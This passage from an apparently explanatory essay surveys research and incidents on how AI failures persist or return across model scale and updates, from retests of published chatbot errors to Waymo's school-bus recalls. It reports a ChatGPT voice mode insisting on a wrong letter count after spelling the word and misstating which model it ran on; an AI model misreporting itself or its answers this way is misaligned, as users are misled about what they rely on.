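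Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of scale and post-training by comparing LLaMA and BLOOM models with and without post-training. Without it, larger models gave considerably more incorrect answers than smaller ones. Post-training sharply reduced avoidance and further increased incorrect answers. The researchers point out that developers had often penalised hedging during post-training, so this wasn't an inevitable result of making models bigger.

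Zhou and colleagues also rated each question by how likely people thought an average person was to get it wrong. Models did worse on questions that people expected to be hard, but they still made errors in almost every range of easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, although it got almost all the basic science questions right. A user who sees a model add two 50-digit numbers might reasonably trust it with "Add 3913 and 92", but they give this as an example of a simple request that can still fail.

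In a separate study, participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even when they recognised that the question was hard. They caught mistakes reasonably well only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, because anyone can check those answers.

The paper's title is slightly stronger than its evidence supports. Much of the avoidance in the earliest models was text that couldn't be read as an answer, which is easy to spot but isn't a sign of caution. The newest model tested was GPT-4, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length. The study is good evidence about how developers improved chatbots up to 2023, when they rewarded answers more than admissions of ignorance, but it doesn't show whether current models still have this problem.

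### When longer reasoning hurts

Since then, developers have increasingly had models do more reasoning before they answer. This usually helps, as the results on the Alice problem suggest. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where it doesn't.

In one set of questions, each prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits there are, so the answer is always two. Between the items and the question, the researchers inserted up to five irrelevant probability statements or pieces of computer code. On the questions with probability statements, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time without extended reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less.

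The researchers tested the effect of longer reasoning both by telling the model how much to think and by comparing the shorter and longer replies among five it gave to each question. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest replies to 30% in its longest, but that drop didn't appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Long reasoning may therefore sometimes be a sign that a model is already confused rather than the cause of the confusion. Opus 4's accuracy fell in both comparisons, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

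Familiar wording also misled models, which tended to look for a difficult solution when the researchers phrased the same trivial question like a famous paradox. Adding more distractors improved o3's performance, perhaps because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

These tasks are rather contrived, since Gema and colleagues designed them to produce this effect. Longer reasoning didn't reduce accuracy on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, and it did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. A weakness that grows with a model's size therefore doesn't necessarily grow with the length of its reasoning.

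*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a related effect on ordinary benchmarks. Across 31 models and 1,485 problems, small models did better than large ones on 115 problems. Limiting the length of answers to these problems raised the large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points. Hakim blames unnecessary elaboration, but that is at most part of the explanation. He picked these problems because the large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt would probably have raised their scores. A comparison with a prompt that changed the wording but not the length would have helped to separate the effect of brevity from the effect of this selection.

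### Errors that come and go

A model can get the same question wrong in two ways. It may give the same wrong answer every time, or it may give different answers on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard decomposition:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always picks B when the answer is C has an error-incoherence of 0, because its answers have no variance.

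In one study, Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters answered the same general-knowledge questions many times. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

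Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when variance falls, so that last result doesn't show that larger models behave more randomly. In an invented example, a small model has a total error of 40, with 20 from bias and 20 from variance. A larger model has a total error of 20, with 6 from bias and 14 from variance. Both kinds of error are lower in the larger model, but its incoherence is 70%, up from 50%.

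The finding affects how to test a fix. If a model fails a prompt on 40% of attempts, it will pass a single retest 60% of the time even if nothing has changed. Inconsistent errors also need a different remedy from consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Averaging helps with questions, but it helps less when an agent takes actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

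For models including o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, errors also became less consistent as reasoning or sequences of actions grew longer. Longer replies had less consistent errors than shorter replies to the same question, even though accuracy was about the same in both groups. Users are giving models longer tasks, so more of the models' failures may be hard to reproduce.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that larger models are less reliable because their answers deteriorate faster as they get longer. In the paper's measurements, larger models start closer to a stronger reference model, but the gap then widens faster. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models make more errors in total, since an answer that starts better can deteriorate faster and still end up better. The paper's figures for how the kind of error changes with model size also come from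 fairly small models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters).

### Answers lost in an update

The claim that no prompt gets worse is the easiest to test, because one clear counterexample is enough. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, calls a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that flip in this way. A positive flip is the reverse, and

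change in error rate = negative flip rate − positive flip rate.

A small improvement in the average can therefore hide large changes in both directions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the altered puzzles, the negative flip rate was 17% (25 of 149 variants). *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) instead divides by the number of cases the old model got right. By that measure the rate is 36%, because the old model solved only about 69 variants. The second figure is more relevant to someone who relies on the old model's correct answers.

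Some negative flips happen by chance. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each prompt correctly, it will answer about 9% of prompts (0.9 × 0.1) correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, even though it hasn't changed. The puzzle study recorded only one answer per variant, so its results can't distinguish chance from real deterioration.

The 2026 paper avoids this kind of noise by making each model's answers reproducible, but still treats negative flips as a regular part of updates. It concludes that no signal available at the time a model answers a question can reliably predict, across updates, whether the next version will get that question wrong. If so, a company that depends on a model has to retest its own cases after each update.

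Earlier work found the same problem in other systems. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that negative flips were common in text classifiers even after very slight changes in training. *MUSCLE* (2024) found them in updates within language model families, such as from Llama 1 to Llama 2, at rates that in some cases exceeded 60%. Rates were higher when the new model was only slightly better overall. They were also high for summaries, but there a small drop in a continuous score can count as a flip, so the largest figures may exaggerate the practical harm.

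Ordinary training does not specifically reward a new model for keeping its predecessor's correct answers, but developers can reduce the number it loses. *MUSCLE* trains a small add-on that makes the new model more compatible with the old one. This lowered the negative flip rate, the share of cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, while keeping most of the new model's improvement.

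An update may also change a model's failure rate without changing its size. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares models before and after training for a friendlier tone. The warmer versions were 7.4 percentage points more likely to give a wrong answer on average, and 8.6 points more likely on medical questions. Someone who compared only successive versions of a chatbot might attribute such a change to the model's size when it came from training for tone.

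### Which claims hold

Average error falls with scale and broader training, for both image classifiers and language models. There are exceptions, but people found most of the clear ones by looking for them. Even in Hakim's results, larger models did better on 715 of his benchmark problems and worse on 115, so size helped on about six in seven of the problems where it made a clear difference.

The error also usually falls on most kinds of input, but not on all. The Qwen3 models improved at every level of difficulty, and the satellite classifiers improved in their worst region. But accuracy at the new hospital was only weakly related to ordinary accuracy, and GPT-4 made little progress on easy questions in several subjects. Broad data makes steady improvement more likely, but a developer still has to measure each kind of input that matters.

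Results for newer language models are similarly mixed. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests models on groups of closely related instructions and gives credit for a group only if the model follows every instruction in it. Newer and larger models generally did better. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.1, so training made a big difference even without a change in size. But Qwen3-14B was more reliable than the larger Qwen3-32B.

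GPT-5 was the most reliable model in that study, but its score was still 18.3% lower on groups of ten variants than on the original instructions. This drop is consistent with individually rare errors, since a model that fails each variant independently 2% of the time will fail at least one of ten about 18% of the time. Errors this rare are still common enough for someone who tries many versions of a request to find one, which is roughly what happens when a question goes viral.

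There is no evidence that larger models respond at least as well to every prompt. Researchers have found negative flips, where a newer model gets wrong what an older one got right, in image classifiers, text classifiers and language models, including in 2026. A known failure can therefore return in a later model even if an earlier one avoided it.

None of these studies can show whether failures become rarer in use, because they test old and new models on the same questions, whereas people give better models harder work and more of it. If people gave a new model the same work as the old one, they would probably see fewer failures. But if they made ten times as many requests, even a fifth of the old error rate would produce twice as many failures.

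## What happened to published failures in later models

Critics of language models often publish prompts that a model gets wrong, and other people rerun those prompts when a newer model comes out. The newer model usually gets them right, but it can do so for several reasons.

In 2020, GPT-3 failed a prompt in which a person has taken some clothes to the dry cleaner's, hasn't collected them and asks where they are. It replied, "I have a lot of clothes." A close variant would replace the clothes with a watch left at a repair shop. A distant variant would test the same ability, keeping track of an object, in a different kind of problem, such as a story in which two travellers swap suitcases. Running all three on each new model would help show why it passes.

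| Why the newer model passes | Published prompt | Close variant | Distant variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter supplies a prepared answer | Passes | No change | No change |
| The training data contained the prompt and a good answer | Passes | May pass | No change |
| The developer trained the model on many similar examples | Passes | Passes | Little change |
| The model has improved generally | Passes | Passes | Passes more often |

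Timing can also rule out that a model learned from a published prompt, if the prompt appeared after the model's training data ended. A more direct test would be to write two matched lists of prompts, publish one and keep the other secret. If later models improved more on the published list, publication must have made a difference. The tester would also need to ask each question many times, record the exact model, and include prompts that the old model got right, since negative flips can only occur on those. None of the retests below does all of this.

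### The lists of failures for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020, Marcus published a set of failures by OpenAI's GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. For example, GPT-2 added one trophy to two and got five. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

GPT-3 came out later that year. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that the model handled all of the same examples well when they were phrased as questions to the physicist Stephen Hawking. Most of GPT-3's training text came from a web archive covering 2016 to 2019, so it is very unlikely to have included Marcus's examples. This is some of the clearest evidence of general improvement, although presenting the model as a brilliant physicist may have helped.

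Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then wrote a new list of prompts for GPT-3 and published six of the model's failures in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so an acquaintance ran the prompts. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests, which covered about 80 examples, most of them run at two settings. GPT-3 got 45% right.

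They had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that it answered sensibly. They therefore called the totals "essentially meaningless" as a measure of GPT-3's ability. The totals do show how unstable these failures were, since every prompt had failed once on a closely related system, yet nearly half of the tests then succeeded on GPT-3.

### Alexander's retest and the reply

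In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander reran nine of the GPT-2 prompts and the six from Technology Review on the latest GPT-3. In *My Bet*, he counted between five and seven of the nine as right, depending on how strictly he marked them, and gave the model 4.5 out of 6 on the others. He argued that critics keep presenting failures as signs of a missing kind of intelligence, and that a larger model of the same type then gets the examples right. He added that Marcus might still be right about the missing ability.

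Alexander also tried a similar example for each prompt to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign of it. He didn't publish most of these similar examples or their results. He claimed that every example got corrected "within a year or two", which was premature because, by his own count, several still failed.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out the larger problem that Alexander had tested only prompts the older model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Chance would also have favoured the new model, because some prompts that fail once will pass on another attempt.

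When Davis and Marcus reran 80 examples from their whole list, the newer model got 50% right, up from 45%. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that seven frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five. This comparison was fairer than Alexander's but too small to show how much GPT-3 had improved. If we treat the tests as independent samples, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

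Their strict marking may also have hidden some progress. They noted that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers, but this hardly affected the score. They marked one answer as a failure because it suggested eating soup with a fork, although it had first suggested asking the waiter for a spoon and also mentioned a straw.

### What the two sides disagreed about

In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw no sign that they had come to understand the world, and he suspected that published examples might have entered their training data. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of reasoning failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4.

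In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned the bet down because he expected Marcus to win it, but he disputed the inference from such failures to a permanent limit. For comparison, he put the same questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems.

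Both men therefore expected known failures to disappear and new ones to turn up. A bet on how much work it takes to find a new failure would have been more useful. In June 2022, GPT-3 failed most of the experiments on new prompts in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022), excluding one type of question that Davis expected it to do well on. Marcus allowed that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs instead of one. If the number of attempts needed to find a failure rises with each model, failures are becoming rarer, even if a determined critic can always find some. Nobody in this exchange recorded that number across models.

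GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered all 15 of Alexander's prompts correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. One commenter reworded a couple of them and GPT-4 did just as well, which is weak evidence that it hadn't memorised the answers. Another objected that training on articles about the failures wouldn't obviously help, because they mostly quote the wrong answers. That is a fair point about Marcus's original lists, but posts like Alexander's also print good answers, so training on them could help.

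In Communications of the ACM in early 2023, Marcus and Davis gave a better example of how familiar questions can mislead a tester. The Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3 could pass tests of understanding other people's false beliefs. In the classic version, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and a child has to say where the owner will look. Kosinski drew his material from two papers that have been cited in more than 11,000 scientific articles. When the object was a bookmark, ChatGPT failed to predict that its owner would look where she had left it. The psychologist Tomer Ullman also found that small changes to the classic problems could make GPT-3 fail.

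Marcus and Davis suggest retraining GPT-3 without any text about these experiments to see whether it would still pass. That would show whether it passes because it has seen the test or because it has a more general ability, but they don't expect this to happen.

### Did OpenAI fix answers by hand?

In 2022, the economist Gary Smith thought OpenAI was using contractors to rewrite individual bad answers from GPT-3. In January, he had asked it four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and had received contradictory replies. When he asked twice more on 18 March, it said no both times. It evaded some other questions that day, such as whether a quarterback should lie down before throwing a football, but answered them properly on 19 March. Smith also knew that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors.

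*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) repeated the accusation and then corrected it. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers", and Smith said he had been mistaken. The contractors had produced training data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 meant to follow instructions better. The data was intended to change the model's behaviour in general, not to answer Smith's question.

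Chance explains at least part of what Smith saw. GPT-3 picks each word at random, with likelier words coming up more often, so the same question can get different answers. Smith had asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. When a commenter regenerated the answer several times, one reply recommended a match and another said either would work.

Smith reported five questions that got evasive answers one day and sensible ones the next, and chance may not fully explain the change. If each question had an even chance of a sensible answer, all five would get one on the second day only about 3% of the time. That result would be less surprising if he asked many more questions and reported only those that changed. An unannounced update to the model could also explain the change. Asking each question 20 times on each day would have done much to show whether the model had changed.

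The prompts that several people retested also show no sign of prepared answers. One was about getting a dining table through a doorway too narrow for it, and GPT-3's answer in 2020 was to saw the door in half. In 2022, Smith was told to serve dinner in the dining room, Alexander to remove the table's legs, and Davis and Marcus to turn the table sideways. A filter would probably have given all of them the same reply. Training on good answers to the prompt could still have produced this variety, so the comparison rules out only the crudest fix, a filter that returns a prepared answer.

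No one in these exchanges documented a case of OpenAI writing an answer to a particular published prompt, but outsiders couldn't rule it out because the company kept its training data secret. Marcus and Davis asked developers to disclose how they train and update their models, and to let people mark test questions for exclusion from training.

### A three-year bet on pictures

The longest of these records is about image generation. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often drew everything a prompt mentioned but combined the parts wrongly, for instance by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox he was holding. Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that this would change by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, including the one with the astronaut and the fox and one for a llama with a bell on its tail. The best model would make ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would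 win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022, same pictures | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Evaluators at Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
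| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed to have won a bet about image generation, based on pictures from Imagen. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He withdrew the claim after Surge's evaluators disagreed. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024), by Surge's chief executive, explained why newer models still fell short. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander reports that Gwern, the writer the bettors had chosen to settle disputes, agreed in 2025 that he had won.

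The rules were generous. A model that drew each prompt correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of getting a given prompt right at least once in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of winning the bet. Vitor later agreed that judging only the best picture had made the task too easy. But GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, so the generous rules don't explain its result.

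In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the outcome of the bet but denied that it showed mastery of combining parts into wholes, because developers can train on any prompt that has been public for three years. His own tests of GPT-4o come close to the design needed to settle this. Given a new prompt much like those in the bet, GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. It failed all four times on a less similar prompt for five characters in a row, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

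The first result is evidence against simple memorisation, and the second shows that the improvement had limits. The second prompt had more requirements, and some of them contradict nearly every picture of the object, so the result doesn't show which difficulty caused the failure. Alexander had found a similar limit when GPT-4o failed to draw a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Most of these elements come from the bet's own prompts, which suggests that the number of relations matters as well as their novelty. He thinks the model has something like the limits of human working memory, but says he can't prove it.

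Davis has rerun his older picture prompts more systematically. For *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2024), he asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a rabbit with four ears. It drew two ears, and when he pointed this out, it drew two again and said there were now four. When he asked for a violin without a bridge, it drew one with a bridge three times. In a July 2025 rerun under the same title (Davis, 2025), the violin was correct. That prompt was obscure compared with Alexander's, so a deliberate fix seems less likely, but one picture is weak evidence.

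Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as a test of image generators since 2022, and in *Image generation* (June 2025) he still found plenty of errors on related prompts. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The pelican on a bicycle was Willison's well-known test. A model could have trained on both tests separately, but it would still have had to combine them.

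### Counting letters

In 2024, many people noticed that chatbots said "strawberry" had two r's, when it has three. The usual explanation is tokenisation. Before a language model processes text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. It might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives only the numbers, so it can count the letters in a fragment only if it has learned the fragment's spelling from other text.

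Commenters had already discussed this when they tested GPT-4 in 2023. One predicted that a model trained on single characters would have almost no trouble with such questions. Another noted that GPT-4 also made mistakes when asked for the third word of a sentence, which tokenisation explains less well because spaces already separate the words. This commenter suspected that training text rarely refers to words by their position. Neither tested their explanation.

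Models that reason before they answer can avoid mistakes in counting letters by spelling the word out first. In February 2025, Marcus reported that ChatGPT had made mistakes on tasks that included counting the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* replies that he had used the free GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled a similar question about American states. Although the two questions used different lists, the exchange shows why a retest should record which model answered.

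The same confusion arose in September 2026, when the content creator Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode in a viral video how many e's there are in "seventeen". Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes how it answered three, spelled the word aloud letter by letter, and still answered three, although there are four. It also said it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee said that an older model, GPT-Live-1, had answered. That model can pass questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so, even after Husk repeatedly objected.

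Tokenisation alone doesn't explain this mistake, because once the voice mode had spelled out the word, each letter was there to count. The video doesn't show whether GPT-6 can count letters, so it doesn't support Landymore's claim that chatbots are as prone as ever to simple errors. But it does show that a company's products can still have a failure that its best model may no longer have. A useful retest would use hundreds of words for each version, since "strawberry" is now too famous to be informative on its own.

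### New kinds of puzzle

One commenter on GPT-4 argued that if some class of problems stays hard for language models, somebody should be able to build a test that they keep struggling with. The ARC-AGI series is a well-known attempt to build such a test. In versions 1 and 2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Version 3 consists of small interactive games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, scores models on puzzles it hasn't published, so they can't recall answers from the web.

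In July 2025, Marcus cited poor results on version 2 as further evidence that models hadn't mastered combining parts. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% by July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. People can solve all of its games, but the best model at the time scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, scored 0.37%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

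A low first score shows that success on an older format doesn't guarantee success on a new one. It is weaker evidence of how often models fail on unfamiliar problems, because the designers looked for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for current models. It also doesn't show that the failures will last. Scores on both versions rose from near zero to more than half of the available points in little more than a year, and on version 3 this took only about six months.

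The fast rise has more than one possible cause. Keeping the test puzzles private prevents models from memorising them, but developers can still practise on the published examples and generate thousands more like them. That would repair one kind of failure without necessarily helping with the next. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9% on the same day with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a game. Most of its failures in the standard setup therefore depended on the software as well as the model.

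Comparing the first scores on successive versions of a test can't show whether models are getting better at new formats in general, because the designers respond to what models have learned to do. Measuring general improvement would require designing a series of new formats without checking them against any model, then recording how well each generation of models does on the first day.

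## Failures in deployed systems and estimates of rare ones

Deployed systems have to handle inputs beyond those chosen for their tests, and their owners rarely publish failure rates. Driverless cars in the United States are a partial exception, because companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which makes many of the documents public.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

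Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for such a bus in Atlanta and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites a single media report, but NHTSA thought there had probably been other incidents because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

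Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to software released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly conclude that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, waiting for a school bus takes priority over getting out of its way. The recall Waymo filed on 10 December formally reported this fix and added no other.

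By this account, the failure was a negative flip, in which an update breaks something that used to work. Unfamiliar inputs had little to do with it, since Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to a company statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. But the account may be incomplete. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. Any before the August release must have had another cause.

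The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all its buses, so it could keep a closer count. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. These are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing the updates until 17 November.

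Later violations are harder to explain away. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation by 1 December. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Five violations in about eight weeks is well below the earlier rate, although schools were closed for some of that time, so the improvement was smaller than it looks. The fix probably removed some failures and left others.

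In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's head of transport as saying that two or three more violations followed. Waymo described the session as data collection, and it was too short to show that the problem was gone. If a car illegally passes one in every thousand stopped buses, it has an 82% chance of committing no violations in 200 trial encounters.

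The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had fixed. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

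A school district may see every case of a car passing a stopped school bus as the same type of failure, but these cases have at least two causes. Some come from how the car's software weighs its priorities, and others from a wrong answer given to the car by a person. Changing how the software weighs its priorities does not prevent the second kind.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and why incidents continued. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the NTSB's investigation also remains open.

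Most incidents could have occurred after the fix even if they had become much rarer per week, because the faulty software was in use for about three months, while nearly a year passed between the end of the repair and the query.

The public counts don't match NHTSA's majority either. By late January, Austin had counted 24 violations and Atlanta nine, and at least 19 of those 33 happened before 20 November. NHTSA must have counted later incidents, incidents elsewhere or a different selection of cases.

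### Rare failures in a fleet with few crashes

When CBS News asked about the buses, Waymo claimed that its cars have five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, and twelve times fewer involving pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also gives the company's figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but nothing in the school bus case contradicts them, and Waymo reports no collisions in any of the bus incidents.

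A fleet can have a good average and still fail badly in one situation. Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the software fault. At two million miles a week, that is one citation per 1.2 million miles. That looks very rare partly because few of those miles involve a stopped school bus. The rate per stopped bus would be far higher, and it is a better measure of the risk to children getting off.

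Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and Waymo's 24 violations are a tiny share of the more than 7,000 that Austin had issued to all drivers by mid-January. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of those who received one violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is a little unfair, because a fleet drives far more than any one person. But all the cars run the same software, so a correction that worked would reach every one of them.

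Waymo has recalled its software for other unusual scenes as well.

- In May 2025, NHTSA (2025) recorded a recall because cars could collide with chains and gates across a road. Waymo had already updated all 1,212 vehicles by the previous December.
- A recall in May 2026 covered cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA (2026).
- In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) recorded another for cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed.

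In response to the construction-zone failures, Waymo (2026) first restricted freeway driving, then began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June. A restriction like this is a patch that changes the system's inputs but not the system itself. While it lasts, it prevents every variant of the failure on those roads, including ones nobody has seen, but Waymo cannot offer the service there.

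These recalls are consistent with Koopman's heavy tail of surprises, but we can't tell from them how heavy the tail is. A recall may reflect one incident or hundreds, and the number of vehicles covered roughly tripled between the first recall and the last.

### The overturned trailer

The crash into an overturned double trailer looks more like a failure on an unfamiliar input. In a Wall Street Journal video quoted by Marcus, Koopman says that the trailer had some lights, but in unusual positions, and that a person would have seen something big in the middle of the road. A driving system that must first recognise what kind of object is ahead may miss one it can't classify.

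Koopman's explanation is plausible but hard to check, because Marcus identifies neither the car nor the date and cites no engineering report. Software that detected the trailer but classified it as a false alarm could have caused the same crash.

Waymo's engineers found that the cars did stop or slow for the school bus, then misjudged whether they were in its way. More training pictures of school buses would probably not have fixed that fault. Someone watching the videos might wrongly conclude that the cars hadn't learned what a stop arm means.

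### What a clean test rules out

Before a failure has happened, a developer can still put a limit on how common it might be. Suppose a system passes all of n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.03%. A chatbot that receives 100 million similar queries a day could fail 30,000 times a day or not at all, and the test is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

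The trials have to be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten trials than to 10,000. The queries in use must also resemble those in the test. If the test omitted a kind of query that makes up 1% of use, the system could fail on every such query, a million times a day, and the test would still have found no failures.

The same arithmetic applies to Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. If its cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week, for instance, ten weeks without a violation would put the 95% upper bound on the violation rate at one in 10,000 encounters. That would be strong evidence of improvement if every violation led to a citation, but a violation at a bus without cameras probably wouldn't lead to one.

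### Forecasting from the worst results in a sample

Recording only whether a model passes or fails each test question hides how likely it is to fail. A model may pass two questions although it would fail the first once in a thousand attempts and the second once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in a five-step method to estimate what will happen with far more queries than anyone has tested.

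1. Draw a sample of queries like those expected in use.
2. For each query, estimate p, the probability that the model's reply shows some unwanted behaviour. One way is to generate many replies. Another is to compute the probability of a particular harmful reply directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
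5. Extend the line to a share of 1/N, where N is the number of queries expected in use. Converting that score back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst of the N queries.

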